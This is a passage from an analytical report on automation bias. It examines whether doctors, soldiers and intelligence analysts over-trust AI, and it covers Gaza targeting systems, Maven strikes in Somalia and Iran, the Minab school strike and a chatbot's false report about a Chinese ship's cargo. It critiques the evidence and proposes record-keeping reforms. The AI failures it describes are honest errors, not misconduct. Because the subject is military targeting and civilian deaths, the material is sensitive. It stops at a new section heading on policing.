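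Detection fell after the AI arrived, by more than chance would easily explain. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so it cannot show that the AI caused the fall. The patients might have been healthier in the second period, or the centres busier. The association remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences they had recorded, but they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

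Comparison centres without AI would have helped. If detection there had fallen by four percentage points over the same months, AI could account for only about two of the six points. A randomised trial would be better still. Researchers could assign some doctors to work with AI for several months and others to work without it, then test both groups unaided.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost skill, or they may have searched less carefully because they had grown used to prompts. A reminder might restore careful searching within a day, but lost skill would take practice to recover. Three months of data cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether the effect lasts.

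This possible loss of skill matters because hospitals rely on clinicians to catch the software's errors. A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas alone is less likely to notice one that the AI has missed. Most experiments on automation bias would not detect this decline, because they last only a few hours or weeks and test people whose skills still come from years of working without AI.

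## Targeting: do people who order strikes defer to the machine?

Deference to AI is harder to study in targeting than in medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a biopsy. An army that strikes the wrong building may never find out, or may keep what it learns secret, and nobody can run a randomised trial of airstrikes. The evidence comes from experiments in which nobody gets hurt and from accounts of real wars by soldiers, journalists and human rights researchers. These two kinds of evidence seem to disagree. Three experiments on military personnel found little sign that they defer to AI, yet an Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds approving each software-generated target.

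### Identifying aircraft in a few seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practiced on five pictures with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more, in which part of the aircraft was hidden. After each judgment, an AI system or a human analyst usually recommended an answer, and the participant could switch. The researchers made the recommendations right or wrong at random.

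The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it more than people who knew nothing or a lot. They scored each participant on knowledge of AI, experience with it and exposure to news and conversation about it. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to a peak of 25% and fell to 16% for those with the highest. This fits the concern that a short demonstration can leave operators worse prepared than no demonstration at all.

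But the curve is weak evidence for this. It compares different people, so it cannot show what happens as one person learns. Very few participants knew a lot about AI, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The curve also counts switches to right and wrong advice together, so someone who switches often may be correcting mistakes. Participants averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five in the practice round, barely better than guessing, and a person who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses little by taking advice.

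Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used only the easier pictures, in which participants could check the AI's answer against all three identifying features.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
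|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of wrong-advice trials, adjusted for age, AI background and other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. For civilians, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' trust was therefore better calibrated, at least to what the researchers told them.

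The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say the AI contradicted the participant's first answer in these trials. But 236 cadets each judged five easier pictures, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there would be about 524 trials with advice whether or not the AI agreed with the cadet. The paper counts 516, which probably includes trials in which the AI agreed. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected right advice, and the experiment would not support the paper's conclusion that rejecting right advice was far more common than accepting wrong advice.

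Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped the cadets, but accept that they cannot prove it. Their regression gives little support for the part about AI, because neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis separated cadets from civilians. The cadets may simply have tried harder at a military task. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, when many more people had used a chatbot. The test measured only commission errors, because participants always gave their own answer before seeing any advice.

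### Israeli personnel and Australian cadets

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied conditions closer to real targeting. They built a detailed replica of a decision-support tool that a military has used to select targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on information from either the tool or human intelligence officers.

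They approved strikes more readily when the information came from the officers, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, explanations led participants to evaluate the tool's recommendations more thoughtfully.

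This is the most relevant of the experiments, because the participants were soldiers and the decision was whether to strike. But comparing the tool with human officers shows which source people prefer, not how often they would approve a bad target from either. In an invented example, soldiers who approved 80% of bad targets from officers and 70% from software would show algorithm aversion and still approve most of the software's mistakes. It is also unclear why the gap disappeared. More detail might help soldiers see which recommendations are sound, or it might just make the software as persuasive as an officer. Shereshevsky himself calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations.

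The Australian Army paid for an experiment that does compare right and wrong advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and either clicked a mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software draws on screen, and some of the labels were wrong.

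Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. The cadets seem to have relied on what they saw themselves, perhaps because the researchers had told them the labels could be wrong.

The cadets often misjudged what they saw. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic regression, they imply that in the clearer version of one set of clips, cadets made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger carried a camera. That would mean they shot most of the strangers who carried cameras. Correct labels could have prevented some of those shots if the cadets had paid attention to them. In real operations, ignoring good advice has killed people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that their combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

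The study had so few participants that it could also have missed a real effect. In the other set of clips, the best estimate was that correct labels roughly doubled the odds of a right decision compared with wrong labels, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out no effect.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) found that civilians flying a simulated drone often deferred to a machine. They saw a rapid series of images of people, each marked as friend or enemy. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which it was and decide whether to fire. A robot gave an opinion at random. When it disagreed with them, participants changed about two-thirds of their decisions, which made them less accurate than if they had ignored it.

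### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known report of soldiers deferring to targeting software is an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, about Lavender, a system Israel used in the war in Gaza. According to Responsible Statecraft, Lavender reportedly gives every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a Hamas militant. Soldiers put the names into a second program, "Where's Daddy", which alerts them when a suspect has gone home. Another system, Gospel, produced targets so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory".

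At one stage Lavender had identified 37,000 potential targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an intelligence source who spent 20 seconds on each target "at this stage" and handled dozens a day. The source claimed to have "zero added-value as a human" apart from approving targets.

One person could approve 37,000 targets in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each. An army that wants to use such a list quickly therefore has a strong reason to shorten its checks. But the source's own workload does not seem to have required 20-second checks, because 50 approvals at that speed take only 17 minutes. The source may have had other duties, or may have thought a longer look would add nothing.

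The Israeli army denied the account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants, that its systems were tools for analysts, and that analysts had to check each target independently. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, the army's principle is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. That principle is compatible with what the source described, since a commander can formally make the decision and still approve whatever the software proposes.

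Later reporting also disputed the 20-second figure. In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues cite a December 2024 Washington Post article and conclude that the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was likely incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under the army's rules of engagement.

The dispute may partly be about which check took 20 seconds. The source described one stage, and other people may have examined the target before or after it. If commanders had decided to accept a certain error rate, a soldier who quickly approved a name was also carrying out their policy, whatever the soldier believed about the software. This would be a failure of the organisation more than automation bias, and teaching the soldier how Lavender fails would do little to fix it. The public evidence does not show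 how many of the 37,000 names received only a brief check, or how many led to strikes.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. The software combines such detections with satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Emelia Probasco in which an Army unit with 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. In the war on Iran, Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 US strikes, according to Foreign Policy in Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*.

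On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Air Force Times cites UN and Iranian officials who counted at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12. Other counts by Iranian authorities range from 155 to more than 175. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separated them by 2016. The school had a website and was active on social media.

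According to Just Security, a preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were likely responsible for the Minab school strike and that stale intelligence had led to the error. More than one person could have caught the error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that the note went unnoticed and the military's systems did not exchange information. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

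In April, an independent investigator sent findings to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. An official quoted in a CNN report carried by KEYT said Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

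It is still unclear whether AI helped select the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified it. Anthropic's language model Claude was built into Maven and, according to The Decoder, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. They considered new technology an unlikely cause and blamed human error. Lawfare argues that the military's deeply flawed process for choosing targets matters more than whether it used AI.

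The best-supported explanation is the outdated record, which listed the building as military and would have misled a human planner as well as an AI system. AI could still have contributed by speeding up the work. If software lets a small staff prepare 1,000 targets for one day, the staff has much less time to re-verify each entry, and the software's output may look current even when its data is ten years old. No published finding shows that this happened at Minab.

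Minab therefore suggests that a chain of well-meaning people can pass on an error that each assumes someone else has checked. It is poor evidence that targeting officers trust AI too much. It is the worst known case of civilian harm in the war so far, and it apparently involved no malicious user or malfunctioning model.

### Maven in Somalia

The strongest attempt to link targeting AI with civilian deaths concerns an earlier campaign, the US strikes in Somalia. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, examines strikes before and after the military introduced Maven there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, which cover strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces and use minimum counts of deaths.

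| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes account for the other 19. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance, because the first period had only 64 strikes.

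Maven's purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks, so a rise in strikes fits what its developers intended. But the rules for strikes also changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI.

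Comparing with a country where the United States had loosened the same rules but not introduced Maven would help separate these causes. Airwars has no such comparison, and it does not know which strikes used Maven. Shabibi acknowledges that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible". Shabibi's narrower finding in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) is sound: the figures contain no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, as advocates claimed it would.

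In October 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two farm workers and blew off the right arm of a third, named Barakat, who told NPR that they were driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

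Here the software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was to conclude that its passengers were a threat, and a person seems to have made that mistake. The detection would still count as a success when measuring the software's accuracy at finding vehicles. But without it, the three men might have driven past unnoticed. A correct output can therefore lead to harm if it directs attention to people the operator knows almost nothing about.

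### Why the laboratory and the battlefield might differ

Low rates of deference can still cause many wrongful strikes when a tool produces thousands of targets. Suppose software proposes 13,500 targets, 5% of them are wrong, and officers approve only 8% of the wrong ones, about the adjusted rate for the West Point cadets. They would reject 621 wrong targets and strike 54. In an experiment, those officers would seem suitably sceptical. Journalists would hear about the 54 strikes but probably never about the rejections, so reports from war are also a biased sample of operators' decisions.

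The experiments also left out most of what makes checking hard in war. Participants had only seconds to identify each aircraft, but there were just ten, and no commander was waiting for more. Pressure that builds over weeks, with an expected number of targets each day, may affect people differently from a countdown. Operators also learn to skip checks when a tool has been right hundreds of times. The AI in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, so a participant who checked carefully would soon have had good reason to distrust it.

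What participants could see may explain even more. The West Point cadets had the aircraft and a guide to its features in front of them, and the Australian cadets watched the stranger on video. Both groups could form their own view, and most of them kept to it. Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory, and they deferred to the robot far more often. A targeting officer may be closer to their position than to the cadets', because a score for a name on a list, or a set of coordinates in a database, gives the officer little to examine independently.

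This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly on targeting officers. The experiments differed in what people could see, but also in participants, task and wording. A useful next experiment would give the same officers the same recommendations, sometimes with the original images and sometimes with only a summary, and compare how many bad targets they approve.

People may also behave differently when researchers are watching. Soldiers know that their profession expects them to scrutinise targets and take collateral damage seriously, and they risk nothing by showing this in an experiment. One reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the Israeli personnel would have reacted the same way if nobody had been watching. Participants could also be less careful than they would be in real operations because, as in the medical experiments, a wrong answer harms nobody.

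Finally, none of these experiments included an error like the one at Minab. The researchers built the tasks so that a careful participant could usually find the right answer on the screen, because otherwise they could not have told overreliance from bad luck. An officer looking at an outdated entry may have nothing on the screen that contradicts it. Following such an entry would count as automation bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, only if contrary evidence was easy to reach. The experiments also did not test Talbert's concern about software that hides alternatives from a commander, because participants always saw the target and answered yes or no.

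The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that soldiers automatically obey a machine. They are much weaker evidence that human review will catch errors in a fast campaign, because catching them depends on what reviewers can see, how much time they have and what their commanders expect of them.

### Records that would settle it

Armies could answer many of these questions if they kept the right records, but a strike in Iraq suggests that the United States does not. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military later admitted one civilian death in these attacks and sent his family a letter of condolence.

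When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI anywhere in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

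The table sets out the records that would separate the competing explanations.

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Did AI propose the target? | A label that stays with the target from the first detection to the strike |
| Did the operator check it? | The evidence the operator opened and the time spent, for rejected targets as well as approved ones |
| Could the operator have known it was wrong? | What the screen showed, including the date of the last verification and any open warnings |
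| Was the recommendation right? | Investigations of a random sample of strikes, as well as those that provoke complaints |
| Did the tool make things better or worse? | The same records from similar units working without it |

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Maven, already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. The military could easily keep that notice attached to any target that results. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) want legislators to ask defence officials how they use AI in targeting and what protects civilians from mistakes. Congress could also require such records as a condition of funding.

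Rejected targets are the hardest to study. An investigator can visit a building after a strike, but usually nobody learns whether a target that an officer turned down was genuine. Real operations therefore cannot give a reliable rate of algorithm aversion, but exercises can. Instructors could run officers through several days of realistic targeting, with the usual tempo and staffing, and hide a few known errors among hundreds of sound recommendations. If the officers did not know which day contained the errors, the results would show how many bad targets they approve and whether that number rises during the week.

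The most useful record of the Minab strike would be what the last officer to approve the target saw. If the screen showed a military building, with no date and no warning, better training in how AI fails would probably not have saved the school, and the fix would have to come from whoever maintains the database and designs the display. If the screen showed that nobody had verified the entry for ten years and the officer approved it anyway, investigators would need to ask whether the officer trusted the system, lacked the time to check or was following an order to proceed.

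## Intelligence analysis: does a false report get caught?

The officer who approves a target usually depends on intelligence analysts, who interpret scattered information and write reports for others to act on. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo and passed on its wrong answer in a report that nearly led US forces to board the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with it.

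### The Chinese ship, step by step

The case began when US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and a special operations analyst asked a chatbot to assess it. According to Israel National News's *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons.

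The analyst used AI again to write up this conclusion in the usual intelligence format, and the report circulated across the military. Commanders treated it as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026). Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military planes were already in the air.

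Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

The analyst was the operator and made a commission error. The commanders relied on a colleague's report and apparently did not know a chatbot was involved. Teaching them how chatbots fail would have helped only if they had some cue to apply the lesson.

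Several facts that would show what went wrong are still missing.

| Open question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| What exactly did the analyst ask? | A leading question, such as whether the cargo could be for nuclear weapons, might have encouraged the wrong answer |
| Was the chatbot a commercial product or a government system, and was it approved for this work? | The analyst may have been a curious operator or may have been following normal practice |
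| Did the report disclose that a chatbot had identified the cargo? | Readers either overlooked a warning or never had one |
| What made officials look again? | A routine check would probably catch similar errors, but a lucky suspicion might not |
| What was the ship carrying? | Without knowing, outsiders cannot judge how reasonable the mistake was |

Officials discovered the chatbot's role only after investigating, which suggests that it was not obvious from the report. Whether the chatbot was commercial may matter less, since a former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

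Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition it depends on whether the analyst had easy access to evidence that contradicted the chatbot. The label fits if the manifest plainly listed something harmless, but the analyst may have had little to check the chatbot's claim against if the entry was vague and the intercepts were ambiguous.

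### Responses and inquiries

Neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon responded to CNN. US Central Command did not immediately answer a request from AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account rests on CNN's anonymous sources, without official confirmation.

Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes their letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. The senators wanted inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to examine the ship incident and the Minab school strike. They also asked whether AI-enabled targeting had caused other significant failures that nobody had disclosed.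 No findings appear to have been made public by early December.

In late October, the ranking members of two House committees made a broader request for a closed-door briefing on AI in military operations. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists the retention of AI-related documents among their concerns. Retention could matter a great deal in a case like this one, because a saved copy of the analyst's conversation would be enough to answer the first question in the table.

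*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University. Shen wants China and the US to set up ways to stop technical failures from escalating into security crises, and thinks they could do this without sharing military models or sensitive data.

### Why analysis differs from medicine

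A radiologist who doubts the software can look at the scan again, but a commander reading an intelligence report usually sees only a conclusion and a short description of the sources. The underlying intercepts may be too secret to share widely, in a language the commander doesn't read, or too numerous to go through. The commander then has to ask someone else to check the claim, which takes time.

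Analysts also find out late, if at all, whether they were right, whereas a biopsy can show within days whether a doctor was right about a tumour. Boarding the Chinese ship might have settled what it carried, but boarding was dangerous, and the report was supposed to justify it. Months later, CNN still could not establish what the cargo was. An analyst who rarely learns which answers were wrong has little chance to learn how much to trust a tool.

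Intelligence analysts also have to allow for deception. A smuggler may falsify a manifest, so a manifest alone does not prove that cargo is harmless. This makes a false accusation harder to correct, because an analyst can dismiss evidence against it as part of the cover story. If a chatbot wrongly says that a shipment of industrial pumps is for a weapons programme, the analyst may treat a manifest that lists pumps for a water company as further evidence of concealment.

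### How an error gains authority as it is passed on

Analysts mostly look for rare things, so even a good tool will raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 suspicious ships carry weapons components. A tool flags 90 of them but also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 ships. Only 90 of the 585 flagged ships, or about 15%, carry components.

Suppose a commander sees the same ship flagged in two reports. If the second report came from an equally good source whose errors were independent of the first, the probability would rise to about 77%. If both reports came from the same chatbot's answer, it would still be 15%. Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when one source appears as two. It is easy to miss because the second report may have a different author and date and may not mention the first.

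False reports went uncaught in intelligence analysis long before chatbots. In 2000 and 2001 the US Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile factories for biological weapons. The number of reports made one man's story look much better supported than it was. German intelligence controlled access to him, and American analysts did not question him until after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By then his claims had reached a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of US assessment, and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations. Nobody found the factories, and he later admitted that he had lied.

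Even the coverage of the ship incident changed slightly as it was retold. According to CNN's text, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes at length, two sources described the boarding preparations and two described the planes, and one person apparently made both claims. A day later, ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributed both details to all four sources. Both summaries are careful enough and the difference is minor, but a reader of ynet's article would think the evidence was stronger than it is. The many articles about the incident also don't confirm one another, because they all draw on CNN.

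Military decision-makers are also used to treating reports in the standard format as reliable, according to ynet. Before AI, a well-formatted report was some evidence that a trained person had spent time on it. Now an analyst can produce the format in seconds, whatever the quality of the analysis. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, suggests that the familiar layout made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

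Each person who handles a report can also assume that somebody else has checked it, as may have happened at Minab. The analyst may expect a reviewer to catch mistakes, while the reviewer assumes that the analyst read the original intercepts.

However, an agency that slowed every report and made claims much harder to circulate might lose more true warnings about schools while stopping more false reports about ships. The Decoder describes how an analyst's correct note about changes at the Minab site went unnoticed.

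### What the standards require

US intelligence agencies already have rules to stop unsupported claims from spreading. After the failures over Iraq, the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and revised it in 2015. It requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain how uncertain their judgements are, separate information from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. A companion directive, 206, requires source citations, so that a reader with the right clearance can trace a claim to its original source.

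Directive 203 also defines probability words as numerical ranges. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, for example, and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. Analysts must keep the probability of an event separate from their confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence. An analyst might think an event likely but have low confidence because the only source is new.

A chatbot's answer can break this chain in several places. Suppose a manifest lists vacuum pumps, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, and an analyst thinks it 80% likely that the manifest is accurate. If it is, there is an 80% chance that an intercepted message about a weapons programme refers to this shipment, and if it does, a 50% chance that the pumps are for that programme rather than for a civilian customer of the same company. The claim that these are pumps for a weapons programme depends on all three being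 true, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 32%. Under the directive, the analyst should call it unlikely.

A chatbot might condense the same material into one sentence saying that the ship is carrying pumps for a nuclear weapons programme. That sentence doesn't separate what the manifest lists from what somebody inferred, and it leaves out the civilian explanation. If the chatbot writes "likely", the word may not correspond to 55% to 80% or to any calculation. An analyst who pastes the sentence into a report would have to go back to the manifest and the intercept to describe its sources properly.

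Asking the chatbot for citations would help, but it would not be enough. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors often abandoned a right answer when a cited passage seemed to support the wrong one. Similarly, a genuine intercept could mention a weapons programme without showing that this ship was involved. The analyst has to check both that the source exists and that it establishes the claim.

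Feng also quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who recommends the traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. That is good advice, but the chatbot in the ship case had already drawn on both public information and signals intelligence, so its conclusion may have looked as if two kinds of source supported it. A useful check would be to read each source separately and see whether it pointed to nuclear components.

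It is not publicly known whether the analyst's report had to meet Directive 203. The directive covers analytic products, while other rules govern reports that pass on raw intelligence. CNN's sources described the report only as a standard intelligence report. A chatbot can blur this distinction. If an analyst gives it raw information and formats its answer as a raw report, the chatbot's inferences may reach readers under rules designed for collected facts.

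The senators want strong standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency could promise that, just as none can promise reports free of human error. Directive 203 has the more achievable aim of telling readers how much a claim depends on weak evidence, so they can decide whether to act on it.

### Evidence from working analysts

Compared with medicine, intelligence analysis has little published research measuring how often working analysts accept wrong advice from AI. Agencies may have run such tests in secret. The public evidence is mostly individual operations and officials' opinions, which don't give an error rate.

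Fortune (2024) describes an early operation in which a Silicon Valley firm used AI to analyse unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking for the US government, with results that far exceeded those of human-only analysis. This is an argument for letting analysts use such tools, because people working without them miss things too. But finding more suspects is an improvement only if enough of them were actually involved in trafficking, which a comparison of totals cannot show.

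*AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a 2024 study by the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, examined how to pass AI-assisted findings to decision-makers. Drawing on research with British intelligence and government officials, it concluded that AI is valuable to analysts but adds to the uncertainty already present in their work. It recommended giving decision-makers a plain account first, with technical detail available on request, along with training and extra expert briefings before high-stakes decisions. These proposals are sensible, but the study did not test whether they lead officials to reject more false reports.

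Researchers can measure analysts' accuracy when agencies cooperate. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what later happened. The forecasts were very good, and when the analysts misjudged probabilities, they were mostly too cautious. These analysts were not using chatbots, so the result is not direct evidence about AI, but agencies could score AI-assisted forecasts the same way and use this result as a baseline. If the AI-assisted forecasts were more confident but no more accurate, that would be evidence of overtrust.

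The ship case calls for a different experiment because the error passed through several people. Researchers could give analysts a realistic file and a chatbot's assessment of it, with errors planted in some of the assessments. They would then pass the analysts' finished reports to officers, who would have to choose whether to act, request more information or do nothing. Only some reports would disclose which statements came from AI. The researchers could then measure how many errors the analysts passed on, how many the officers caught, and whether disclosure helped officers catch errors or just made them distrust sound reports as well.

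### Caught, but late

The Maritime Executive takes the reassuring view that the incident was only a misuse of resources because officials caught the error in time. People who consider malicious users the more pressing concern could cite it as an example of existing institutions working. Officials examined the evidence before sending armed personnel onto a Chinese ship, and they were willing to stop an operation already under way.

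But catching one false report doesn't show how often such reports are caught. A source told CNN that AI errors of this type were not isolated within the intelligence community, and nobody has published how many there were or how far they got. The danger of boarding a Chinese ship may also have prompted the closer look, so a false report that only put a company on a watch list or sent a drone to follow a truck might never be examined as closely.

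Omission errors are even less likely to come to light this way, because the check that worked in this case could catch only false alarms. If the chatbot had wrongly described a real weapons shipment as harmless, no planes would have been in the air and officials would have had no reason to re-read the report.

An early check would be valuable even if late checks are good. Suppose 100 false reports would each set off a dangerous operation, and a last-minute review stops 90 of the operations, so ten go ahead. If a second person also checked each report before it circulated and caught half the errors, 50 false reports would reach the last-minute review and five would get through. The early check would also prevent 45 operations from being started and then abandoned, and each abandoned operation carries some risk of an accident or a misunderstanding. These figures assume that the errors the early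 check misses are no harder to spot than the rest.

In 1983, a computerised warning system indicated an American missile launch. Keating recalls that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged it a false alarm and decided not to alert his superiors. Petrov had two advantages that the commanders preparing to board the Chinese ship lacked. He saw the warning before anyone had turned it into a report, and he knew it came from a computer.

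Agreements to keep people in control of nuclear weapons do not solve this problem. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that AI should not have the authority to launch them, but the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI elsewhere in the system could give leaders false confidence in the information they use to make decisions. A president could personally make the final decision based on a chatbot's mistake.

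The organisation is partly responsible in the ship case. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The Pentagon also has principles requiring its AI to be traceable and reliable, but CNN reported that safety procedures vary across military and intelligence organisations, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. By February, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). An analyst told to experiment, without a clear rule on what to verify, could make this mistake while doing what the organisation had asked.

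Some fixes for outdated intelligence would not catch a faulty inference. Keating reports that after Minab, Palantir changed Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. That could catch a building record that is ten years out of date. It would be less likely to catch the error about the Chinese ship if the manifest and intercepts were current and the chatbot drew the wrong conclusion from them. To catch that kind of error, someone would have to read the manifest and intercepts and check whether they support the conclusion, preferably before the report leaves the analyst's office.

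## Policing: does a computer's suggestion replace evidence?

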